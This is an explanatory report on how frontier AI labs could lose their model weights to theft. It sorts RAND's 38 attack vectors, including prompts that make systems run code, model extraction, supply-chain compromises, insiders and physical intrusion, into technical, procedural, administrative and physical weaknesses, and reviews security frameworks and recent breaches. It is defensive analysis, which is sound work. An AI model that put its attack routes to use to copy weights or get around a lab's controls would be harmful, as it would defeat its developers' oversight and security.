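# Where AI labs are weakest against theft of model weights: technology, procedure, administration and physical security

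## What would a thief take, and what counts as a weakness?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model acquires in training, and they determine what it does afterwards. A developer feeds text, images or other data through a large network of simple arithmetic units and adjusts the numbers that connect the units until the outputs become useful. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Some developers publish these files as "open weights" for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only access to the models.

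A thief who copied those files could run the model without its developer. The main public work on how such a theft might happen covers frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Fourteen of them were senior staff at frontier AI companies.

### What a copy is worth

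Training a model is expensive, but running it is cheap. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In 2024, it estimated that running a trained model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government could respond to AI threats, says that stolen weights would give a thief the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost in some cases, though not all.

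The thief also escapes the developer's control. A lab that sells access can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and resell the victims' access to AI models. One of them made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. But the resale service had repeated outages, probably because victims noticed and revoked the keys, and a developer has no similar way to cut off a stolen copy of the weights.

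Theft can also remove a model's safeguards. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says of openly published models that "those safeguards are gone". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the risks of general-purpose AI, stolen weights would likely pose similar risks, potentially without any of the mitigations, because a thief has none of a legitimate company's legal or commercial reasons for caution.

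A stolen copy is still worth somewhat less than the original, because it becomes outdated and the thief does not receive the lab's next model. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, which would help a thief who trains his own models.

According to RAND, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture besides the files. The architecture, which is the structure of the network that the weights fit into, is a weak barrier because it is a small piece of information, many researchers and engineers have to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights. Thieves differ more in their access to computing power, and how much that difference matters depends on the size of the files.

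### How large the files are

The size is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Two bytes is a common choice, so for a model with one trillion parameters:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 TB. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would reduce that to 1.4 TB, though this usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

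Running the trillion-parameter model requires holding those 2 TB in fast memory. That takes 25 chips with 80 GB each, plus more memory for the data the model is working on. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, also notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. An amateur might therefore steal a frontier model and be unable to use it. For a state, or a criminal group that can rent or hijack processors, the obstacle is mostly financial.

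Size also matters on the way out. Security specialists call the unauthorised removal of data exfiltration, and RAND counts the bulk of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block. How large an advantage depends on the connection:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to move 2 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | about 4.5 hours |
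| 100 megabits per second | almost 2 days |
| 1 megabit per second | about 6 months |

The size of the files gives a lab real protection if it caps or monitors its outgoing traffic. Without either measure, a thief could copy them out overnight. The table doesn't cover a thief inside the building, who could carry the files out on a 2 TB drive that fits in a pocket.

### Where the weights have to be

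Weights are easier to guard than research methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that methods sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas a lab can centralise its weights on secured servers. But a lab also has to use its weights. RAND names five settings in which weights need protection, and each one adds copies of the weights, or people and programs with access to them.

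The first setting is training. The weights change constantly during a run, and engineers save the state at intervals so that a crash does not destroy months of work. Late in the run, each saved state is very nearly the finished model. In the research setting, staff alter a trained model, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), and every experiment can leave another full version behind. Internal deployment puts the model on servers that the lab's employees use all day, so a thief who takes over an employee's account starts out close to the model.

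Public deployment goes through an API, an interface through which customers' programs send requests and receive answers. Heavy demand requires many servers, with a copy of the weights on each group, and anyone with an account can send input to the software around the weights. Customers can also try to imitate a model by collecting its answers, but this does not involve taking the file. In the fifth setting, another organisation runs the model on its own premises. The lab then depends on that organisation's staff, patches and locks, and can do little to check them.

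RAND observes that most of these uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights. Researchers can often work through a restricted interface that returns results without releasing the weights file. Much of the discussion of weaknesses below depends on whether a lab has built such an interface.

### Who might try

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", according to the skill and resources behind them:

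- OC1 covers amateurs: hobbyist hackers, and more experienced ones who send the same attack to everybody and see what opens.
- OC2 covers professionals who make a moderate effort, either skilled individuals or capable groups for whom the target is not a priority.
- OC3 covers cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organisations and insiders, who are people with legitimate access who misuse it.
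- OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the top cyber nations can mount more than 100 times a year.
- OC5 covers the rare, top-priority operations of the most capable states, with dedicated teams that develop attacks for one particular target.

These classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency can run an OC4 operation one month and an OC5 operation the next. Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it. OC3 covers both a disgruntled employee and a criminal gang, which have little in common. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though it concedes that the necessary measures only partly overlap. RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop the class with the same number.

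### Four kinds of weakness in one theft

RAND's catalogue lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and groups them mostly by what the attacker does. Sorting them by what the defender got wrong is more useful for deciding what to fix.

A technical weakness is a flaw in software, hardware or cryptography, including their design. A procedural weakness is a working rule that is missing or badly designed, or that staff do not follow. Examples include late patching and untracked copies. An administrative weakness is a management decision that leaves a gap, such as a decision about whom to hire, who gets access, who can overrule the security team or which suppliers to trust. A physical weakness is a gap in the protection of buildings, rooms, equipment or the signals that equipment gives off.

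Here is an invented theft that uses all four kinds of weakness. An engineer at a lab opens a link in a message that appears to come from the company's help desk. The lab has no rule that staff confirm such messages by phone, which is a procedural weakness. The thief then takes over her laptop through a flaw in its browser, which is a technical weakness. The vendor fixed the flaw three weeks ago, and the lab's failure to install the fix since then is another procedural weakness.

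Her job is to measure how fast the model responds, which does not require reading the weights. Her manager gave the whole team full access anyway because separate permissions took too long to arrange, which is an administrative weakness. The thief, now logged in as her, finds that the lab caps traffic to the internet, so he copies the files across the internal network to a workstation in a small branch office. An accomplice enters the office through an unguarded delivery entrance, which is a physical weakness, and leaves with the drive.

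These kinds of weakness overlap, so reasonable people could classify this theft differently. If the patch was late because management let engineers postpone restarts indefinitely, the delay is also an administrative weakness. If the lab had not capped its traffic, the thief would have sent the files out over the internet, and the unguarded exit would have been a technical weakness. Any count of procedural breaches therefore depends on how the person counting classifies such cases.

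Most thefts need several weaknesses. RAND's experts scored an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if he would need further attacks to get them out. Suppose, hypothetically, that a thief has a 50% chance of getting past each of the four steps (the message, the browser, the access and the exit). If the steps are independent, he succeeds one time in 16. If narrower permissions cut his chance at the access step to one in ten, his overall chance falls to one in 80. This is the argument for defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection.

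But if the thief can write to ten engineers instead of one, the first step becomes almost certain to succeed, and his overall chance, with the permissions left wide, rises to about one in eight. The layers may not be independent either, since one overworked administrator can be responsible for the late patch, the wide permissions and the missing alarm. Some thefts also need far fewer steps. For example, an employee whose job includes reading the full weights needs only a way to get them out of the lab.

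### Has anyone stolen a lab's weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. It does mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

A later case, at Fireworks AI, complicates this. The California company, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, disclosed two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group took billing data and secrets (the keys that let people and programs log in), according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the second, the intruders came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines, and reached datasets and "other AI-related data". The exposed material included unfinished model weights belonging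 to a small number of customers, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), which summarizes the company's bulletin of 9 November.

So intruders did reach weights that were not public. It is less clear whether they took complete files. According to 杨, they were looking for access tokens to resell, so the weights may have been incidental. Fireworks is a hosting company, and Инк describes its business as giving developers access to open models, which suggests that the unfinished weights were customers' adaptations of models that anyone can download. The December 2025 finding still appears to hold for frontier labs, since no confirmed theft of their weights had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

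Several other events resemble weight theft but belong in different categories. Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024 were leaked by people who had legitimate copies. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back as too dangerous to release, by guessing where it was located. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses the word "leaked", but it describes access to the model, which is different from having its weights.

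In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. If the report is right, the two labs' security is roughly adequate against criminals and insiders but would probably fail against a capable state. The report is evidence of exposure and does not show that any state has tried to steal the weights.

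The absence of recorded thefts is not very reassuring, because a copied file leaves the original where it was and a lab may not notice the loss. Many of the national security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most long-running intrusions of this sort last for years before anyone discovers them. The record is thinnest for the attackers who are best able to use what they take. Because there are no known thefts to count, any judgement about which weaknesses matter most has to rest on experts' estimates, breaches in which the thieves took something else, and inference.

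## How do security frameworks sort the weaknesses?

A security framework is an organised list of attacks to expect, measures to take, or both. Its headings affect who handles each weakness. A company will probably give everything under "physical security" to the people who run its buildings, and a weakness that fits under no heading may be assigned to nobody.

RAND published the main public framework for securing model weights in 2024. Most later proposals aim for one of its five security levels.

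### Building the list

Twenty of the 32 experts whom RAND interviewed worked in information security for government, the security industry or frontier AI companies. Ten more were other senior staff at frontier AI companies or independent AI experts who had worked at one. Only two specialised in insider threats. The panel therefore knew most about defending networks, and agreed more about ordinary hacking than about spies, suppliers and break-ins.

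The researchers collected possible attacks from the interviews and published work, then looked for cases of each being used against a real system. They kept an attack with no public example if most of the experts who commented on it considered it new but likely, as with several attacks specific to AI. They also kept an attack if several experts attested to real but non-public cases, as with a few methods that only some states use.

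The experts then estimated how feasible each attack was for each of the five attacker classes. They saw the draft estimates, suggested changes and discussed them in workshops. RAND used the results to place each defensive measure in the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack. If professional hackers (OC2) can manage an attack and amateurs (OC1) cannot, the defences against it start at SL2. RAND adjusted the levels in further rounds with the experts to account for measures that depend on each other and the need for several layers of defence.

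RAND left out attacks that are unlikely to play a part in weight theft, such as corrupting a model's training data. It also chose not to use the structure of MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known catalogue of attackers' techniques, partly to avoid terminology unfamiliar to outsiders. RAND's own categories are "primarily for readability", and they organize the report more than they explain how thefts happen.

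### Thirty-eight attacks and four kinds of weakness

The table below uses RAND's nine categories and gives the number of attack vectors in each. This report adds two columns for what the defender got wrong. The main weakness is whatever a lab would most naturally change to stop the attack. The table lists a second weakness where a different kind of change would also do much to stop it.

| Category | Attack vector | Main weakness | Second weakness |
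|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws with a patch that the lab has not installed | Procedural | Technical |
| | Known flaws with no complete patch | Technical | |
| | Individual zero-days (flaws that the vendor does not know of or has not fixed) | Technical | |
| | Zero-days in large numbers | Technical | |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Social engineering (tricking staff) | Procedural | Technical |
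| | Guessing or cracking passwords | Procedural | Technical |
| | Finding exposed passwords or keys | Procedural | Technical |
| | Turning limited access into wider access | Technical | Administrative |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Flaws in encryption or authentication | Technical | |
| | Backdoors (flaws that someone put in on purpose) | Technical | Administrative |
| | Ordinary bugs in access control software | Technical | |
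| | Stolen secrets on which a whole protocol depends | Technical | |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Wrong settings, or a policy that nobody put into effect | Procedural | Technical |
| | Extra, less secure copies | Procedural | |
| | Weaker alternative ways to log in | Technical | Procedural |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | Technical | |
| | Sabotage of machine-learning suppliers | Administrative | Technical |
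| | Prompts that make the system run code | Technical | |
| | Model extraction (working out weights from a model's answers) | Technical | |
| | Model distillation (training an imitation on the answers) | Technical | |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Crossing an air gap (reaching machines with no outside network link) | Procedural | Technical |
| | Side channels (reading secrets from power use, radio signals or sound) | Physical | Technical |
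| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Physical | Technical |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Walking up to a sensitive machine | Physical | Procedural |
| | Leaving infected USB devices for staff to find | Procedural | Technical |
| | Getting at devices in homes, hotels or airports | Physical | Procedural |
| | Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | Physical | Technical |
| | Breaking into protected hardware | Physical | Technical |
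| | Armed break-in | Physical | |
| | Military takeover | Physical | |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Services and equipment that the lab uses | Administrative | Technical |
| | Outside code in the lab's own software | Administrative | Procedural |
| | Vendors with access to the lab's data | Administrative | |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and persuasion | Administrative | |
| | Extortion | Administrative | |
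| | Planting a job candidate | Administrative | |
| | Leverage over the lab, for instance through an investor | Administrative | |
| | Access that the lab's leaders approve | Administrative | |

The main weakness is technical for 13 of the 38 attack vectors, administrative for nine, procedural for eight and physical for eight. Half of the vectors also have a second weakness, which is technical in 13 of those 19 cases.

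Some of these assignments are debatable. Extortion counts as administrative because a lab's managers decide how many people have access worth threatening them for, although the lab cannot stop criminals from making threats. RAND puts infected USB sticks in its physical category, but the attack works because an employee picks one up and plugs it in, so a rule against doing that would help. RAND considers it more reliable to configure the machines to refuse or report unknown devices, so the weakness could also be called technical.

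### Why the count does not measure risk

Of the 38 ways to get at the weights in this table, 25 are mainly non-technical, but 26 involve a technical weakness. Readers can infer little about risk from either figure.

Some vectors are broader than others. RAND splits attacks on software flaws into four vectors, according to whether a patch exists and how many unknown flaws the attacker has. Social engineering is a single vector, although RAND's appendix describes two versions: mass mailings and messages tailored to one person or organisation. If RAND had counted those separately, there would be nine procedural weaknesses, the same number as administrative ones, with no change in any lab's security. The vectors also overlap. An attack on machine-learning software is a special case of running unauthorised code, and a backdoor in a purchased product can also be a supply chain attack.

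The count also gives every attack method equal weight, regardless of how often attackers try it and how often it works. In the table, tricking an employee with an email counts as much as a military takeover. Suppose attackers try one method 1,000 times a year with a 1-in-500 chance of success, and another once a year with a 1-in-20 chance. The first succeeds twice a year on average and the second once in 20 years, but each adds one to the count.

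RAND's list of attack vectors also tends to understate the part that management plays, because many bad management decisions are not attacks. A security team's lack of power to delay a product launch, for example, is not among the 38 vectors, though it may leave several of them open. RAND covers it only on the defensive side, where SL4 calls for a security team with the power to refuse compromises that other stakeholders want.

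A lab also cannot measure its safety by the number of attack vectors it has dealt with, because it could close 37 routes and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy. RAND points out that different attacks can be independent routes to the weights, so extra spending on software security does not make up for a gap in physical protection or in the handling of staff.

### What each security level adds

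RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL3 should also have everything in SL1 and SL2. The main additions are:

- SL1 covers standard tools and good habits, such as multifactor authentication, regular updates, access logs and permissions no wider than each job requires. RAND advises companies at this stage to rely on existing security products, because home-made ones are more likely to introduce flaws.
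- SL2 applies established good practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers and off employees' own machines, the lab monitors copies across its network, and outsiders review its security. The level is not meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.
- SL3 adds insiders and organised criminals. Fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through an interface that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval, and the lab checks its whole supply chain.
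- SL4 is the first level aimed at state operations. At critical points it no longer relies on software alone, so hardware limits how fast data can leave. It also calls for confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and releases the keys only to approved code. The lab vets its investors and tightens the protection of its buildings.
- SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network except when they are in production use. The lab buys hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or makes its own, looks for zero-days itself, and accepts interruptions of service for the sake of security.

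The required number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the higher levels must withstand attackers with more zero-days (unknown flaws). Two or three layers may stop an attacker with two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can probably get through all of them.

SL1 consists largely of measures a company can buy or switch on, and its one personnel measure is basic training for new employees. The higher levels increasingly restrict who may do what, and RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about the levels above.

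Each of RAND's security levels combines a goal, stopping a certain class of attacker, with a benchmark, the experts' estimate of the minimum measures needed to reach it. A lab can therefore have every measure on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3, for example because someone left a copy of the weights on an unmonitored server. RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

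### The same weakness under older headings

The HIPAA Security Rule, the US regulation that protects electronic health records, divides its requirements into administrative, physical and technical safeguards. As issued in 2003, it had nine administrative standards, four physical and five technical. The administrative group includes risk analysis, decisions about access, staff training and contracts with outside companies. The rule has no separate group for procedures because its definitions of all three groups include policies and procedures.

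ISO/IEC 27001:2022 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified as meeting it. It includes a reference list of 93 controls, which are measures to prevent, detect or limit a breach. Of these, 37 are organisational, eight concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a much larger catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. NIST used to divide the controls into management, operational and technical classes. The operational class covered controls carried out mainly by people, so it grouped guards, staff screening and software patching together. NIST dropped the classes in the fourth revision, in 2013, because many controls had properties of more than one class.

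The next table matches some typical weaknesses to the frameworks' requirements. The matches are approximate because several of the weaknesses come under more than one requirement.

| Weakness | HIPAA Security Rule | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | NIST's former classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff have wider access than their jobs require | Administrative | Organisational | Technical |
| A patch goes in weeks late | Administrative | Technological | Operational |
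| The lab hires people without vetting them | Administrative | People | Operational |
| Nobody records a portable drive that holds a copy | Physical | Physical | Operational |
| A delivery entrance has no guard | Physical | Physical | Operational |
| The lab relies on a careless supplier | Administrative | Organisational | Management |

Only the entrance and the portable drive fall under the same heading in both HIPAA and ISO. Excessive access, which matters a great deal for weights, is an administrative problem under HIPAA and a technical one under NIST's old classes. Because of these different headings, two analysts could study the same breaches and reach opposite conclusions about whether technology or management was to blame.

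Dual authorisation, a control that requires two people to approve a sensitive action, illustrates why NIST gave up its classes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to operations on the weights. Managers have to decide who may approve, which is administrative, and staff have to examine each request before they agree to it, which is procedural. The standard also calls for technical enforcement, for instance by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. According to NIST's current text, which the standard reproduces, one control can have "technical, administrative, and physical aspects".

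A weakness's category is a better guide to who has to fix it than to how much of the risk it accounts for. For example, if the two approvers approve every request without checking it, better cryptography will not help, and somebody has to change how they work.

### Controls written for AI labs

RAND's 2024 report describes what a lab should defend against and outlines how. More recent work is meant to turn that guidance into requirements that a lab can implement and an assessor can check.

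RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted them from SP 800-53, which many security teams already know. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a single control can help against several of them.

The scope of SL3 seems to have changed little since 2024. The earlier scores rated eight of the 38 vectors as feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders, which leaves 30, although the earlier and current lists may not match exactly. RAND designed the new controls to be introduced in steps within six to 12 months. This is a planning estimate, and a lab that already keeps its weights in a few places would finish faster.

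Another RAND table lists 19 controls specifically for model weights, in ten groups that include access control, encryption, network security, physical security and patching. None of them covers staff vetting, presumably because the table deals with measures applied to the weights and the systems around them. A lab that treated the table as a complete checklist would not screen for planted employees. The table also recommends regular backups in secure locations. Backups protect against losing the weights, but they create extra copies, which are one of the 38 attack vectors, so the lab would have to track and guard them as carefully as the original.

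The SL5 Task Force, a project within the Institute for Security and Technology, is writing a standard for the highest security level, SL5. Its participants include decision-makers at AI labs, data centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders, according to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

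The draft divides the work into network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain security, and lists detailed requirements under ten of NIST's control families. But it mainly organises protections by how close something is to the weights. Labs would run a separate network with no connection to the outside world, containing "weight enclaves" for the few systems that need direct access to the weights. Only code that the lab has tested and signed could run in an enclave, and a physical limit on outgoing data would make it hard to remove the weights even if other defences failed. Staff are also sorted by their closeness to the weights, into five sensitivity levels from ordinary employees to custodians of the weights.

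This arrangement avoids some of the trouble of sorting weaknesses by kind, because it is much easier to establish whether a machine can reach the weights than to decide whether excessive access is a technical or an administrative problem. It also lets a lab concentrate its most expensive measures on a small area and leave researchers more freedom outside it.

Version 0.1, dated March 2026, deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, security features in chips and systems for vetting staff. Thiergart and colleagues state that many other controls are necessary, so a lab that met every requirement in the draft would still not be at SL5. The draft is, however, broader in scope than RAND's 2024 report, because it covers research methods as well as weights, and sabotage as well as theft.

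It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government has the authority and capabilities that SL5 requires for counterintelligence and physical isolation. The case is stronger for counterintelligence, because a company can disconnect a network and build thick walls around it but has no spies to find out who is trying to place an agent on its staff. RAND took a similar but more cautious view in 2024, when it wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and that fully achieving it would probably require help from the national security community.

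Other proposals divide the work differently. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo divides a national programme into hardware, software, personnel, facilities, and support that spans all four. RAND has extended its five levels to the protection of research methods.

The European Union takes a more flexible approach. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter lists measures for general security, protecting stored weights, securing the interfaces that give access to them, countering insider threats, and testing all these defences. A developer first states which attackers it intends to stop, and may then replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

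This flexibility suits companies whose systems differ, but it makes the companies harder to compare, because two developers can both follow the appendix while preparing for different attackers and using different measures. RAND acknowledges that its fixed levels have the opposite drawback, because a prescriptive list can draw a lab's attention away from its own particular problems.

### What the boundary leaves out

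Assessing a lab's security starts with deciding which systems to assess. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation defines this scope itself, and the certificate covers only what is within it.

Suppose a lab obtains a certificate for its API and the servers behind it. The auditors examine permissions, patches and logs on those servers and find them in good order. The audit doesn't cover the lab's research cluster, where 200 employees fine-tune copies of the same model with far fewer restrictions. The certificate is accurate, and it may be enough for a customer who wants to know whether the lab will protect his data. But it gives almost no information about whether someone could steal the weights, because a thief can take them from the cluster.

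Companies often seek certificates to reassure customers, so the boundary naturally follows the customers' data. Weights travel more widely inside a lab than that data does, and many copies exist before any customer sees the model. Thieves have exploited similar gaps in other industries. According to RAND, attackers broke into a system where Uber kept backups of user data, which was separate from its live service and less secure. Similarly, intruders at Fireworks AI reached unfinished weights through development machines.

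An assessment with the right boundary can still miss the weights if its standard was not written for them. For example, labs save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. An ordinary auditor may mistake these for routine backups, but a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards do not sufficiently cover access controls for the systems that handle checkpoints.

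The SL5 draft addresses this by setting the boundary itself instead of leaving the choice to the lab. Any system with a network path to the protected information must be inside the secure zone, regardless of its purpose or which team owns it, so the research cluster in the example would be included. The rule works only if the lab knows where all its copies of the weights are, which is why RAND asks for central control of the copies as early as SL2 and calls it a prerequisite for many other protections.

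Someone also has to check that companies follow security rules. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared seven US systems for enforcing such rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that these systems depend on capable leadership, clear requirements, verification and enforcement, and that companies leave more gaps when any of these is weak.

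They then sketched four arrangements for AI. Under government-enforced standards, officials would inspect labs in person and try to break in themselves. A scheme for companies that sell to the federal government, or a certificate run by the industry itself, would rely on regular scans and periodic audits by outside assessors. The last option is self-regulation with some help from government. Mitch and colleagues expect government standards to bring the highest security and the heaviest burden on industry, and self-regulation to bring the lowest security and no burden. They designed these arrangements themselves, so their judgements are plausible but untested. How well each arrangement handles the boundary problem depends on whether the inspector or the lab decides where to look.

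Outsiders have only rough estimates of where the labs stand. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was publicly stated. The other estimate comes from a December 2026 Financial Times report, which put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

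The two accounts are consistent with slow progress over a year and a half, but they may describe different systems. A lab could be at SL3 on the servers that run its public model and at SL2 on its research cluster. If both hold the full weights, a thief only has to get past the SL2 defenses on the research cluster.

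## How far do flaws in software and hardware expose the weights?

A thief who wants the weights on a lab's research cluster has to get past software at almost every step, from an employee's browser and the login system to the programs that load the model. A flaw in any of these can bring the thief closer to the weights. Most of a lab's software never handles the weights, though, so the flaws most useful to a thief are in the small part that has to read them and in whatever protects that part.

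RAND's experts scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The table gives RAND's scores for the main technical routes.

| Technical route | What it gives the attacker | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw with no complete patch | Control of a program or machine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
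| Individual zero-day | The same, with less risk of detection | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Zero-days in large numbers | A way through several layers in a row | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Flaw in encryption or authentication | Secrets, or a forged identity | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Bug in access control software | Permissions that nobody granted | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Flaw in machine-learning software | Control of a program close to the weights | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
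| Prompt that makes the system run code | A foothold on the servers that answer users | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Compromised code dependency | The attacker's code inside the lab | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Side channel | Small secrets, such as keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction | Some of the weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model distillation | An imitation of the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Criminals and insiders (OC3) have a 60% to 80% chance of succeeding with four of these routes. But the scores assume an average technology company with only the basic defences of SL1, so a frontier lab should be harder to attack. They also date from 2024, before AI systems became good at finding flaws.

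### Zero-days

A lab cannot patch a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. Attackers can look for zero-days themselves or buy them. RAND gives market prices between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the product. It also cites an earlier study in which the median zero-day stayed secret for five years after an exploit developer found it.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a program can do whatever that program could do. A flaw in a picture viewer on a laptop may expose one employee's files and logins. A flaw in the software that divides a server among several users may expose the memory of every program on that server, including the one running the model. At SL3, RAND therefore calls for the code that reads the weights to be small, offer only simple kinds of access and use as little outside code as possible. This reduces the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker could try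 to get in.

The market price of a zero-day is a poor guide to what an attack costs a state. The state has already paid for its stock of zero-days and can use each one against many targets, although each use raises the risk that someone discovers the flaw. According to RAND, China also requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the vendor. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company.

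Independent security layers help only if they do not share a flaw. If all four layers that RAND asks for at SL4 ran on the same operating system, one zero-day in that system might let an attacker through all of them.

### Authentication and encryption

RAND expects that only a few capable states can break basic encryption methods, but an attacker can instead look for weaknesses in how the lab generates keys, where it stores them, and how its servers check that a login is genuine.

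The service that issues logins is an especially valuable target. In the SolarWinds breach, attackers forged the tokens that prove a user's identity to Microsoft's cloud, and could then enter the affected organisations' accounts there. A forged identity is harder to notice than a break-in, because the attacker's activity is logged as if it were an authorised user's. A state that has found such a flaw can also reuse it with little extra effort. RAND thinks it could do so 10,000 times a year, though each use might reveal the method.

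Many companies use single sign-on, which lets an employee reach many services with one login. RAND recommends it even at SL1 because it lets the company enforce strong login rules in one place. But a flaw in how the services share logins can let an attacker who breaks into an unimportant service reach an important one.

### Software that handles the model

The programs that train and run a model have to load its weights, so an attacker who controls one of these programs may not need further permission to access the weights. RAND's experts mostly agreed that their estimates for attacks on AI software were very uncertain, and RAND noted that these estimates could change quickly.

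Pickle files, which researchers have long used to save models, can contain code that runs when a program opens them. If a researcher downloads someone else's model to compare it with the lab's own, and opens it on the cluster that holds the lab's weights, the file could run an attacker's code with the researcher's permissions.

Attackers can also exploit software that acts on users' text. BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* describes a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing and editing code. Codex copies a customer's code into a temporary machine and uses a short-lived token to log in to GitHub, a service that stores code. An attacker could use the flaw to run commands on that machine and steal the token.

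OpenAI issued a first fix on 23 December 2025, the day after it replied to BeyondTrust, and was still hardening the software on 30 January. It rated the flaw critical. The stolen tokens would have given access to code, but not directly to OpenAI's weights. The fixes also limited what the tokens could access, which makes the next flaw of this kind less useful to an attacker.

### Compromised code dependencies

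Programmers usually install packages of other people's code from public collections such as npm and PyPI, and those packages install further packages. An attacker who takes over one of them can add malicious code, which runs on every machine that installs the new version. The attacker can therefore run code on a lab's machines without first breaking into the lab.

A supply-chain attack known as Mini Shai-Hulud hit OpenAI in 2026. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Confirms Employee Devices Were Breached in Massive npm Supply-Chain Attack*, the attackers compromised two employees' devices, reached a limited part of the company's internal code and stole a small number of credentials. OpenAI said it found no evidence of damage to its production systems or core intellectual property. In another case, the company downloaded a compromised version of Axios, a widely used programming package,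 and had to replace the certificates that identify its Mac software as genuine, Hackread reported.

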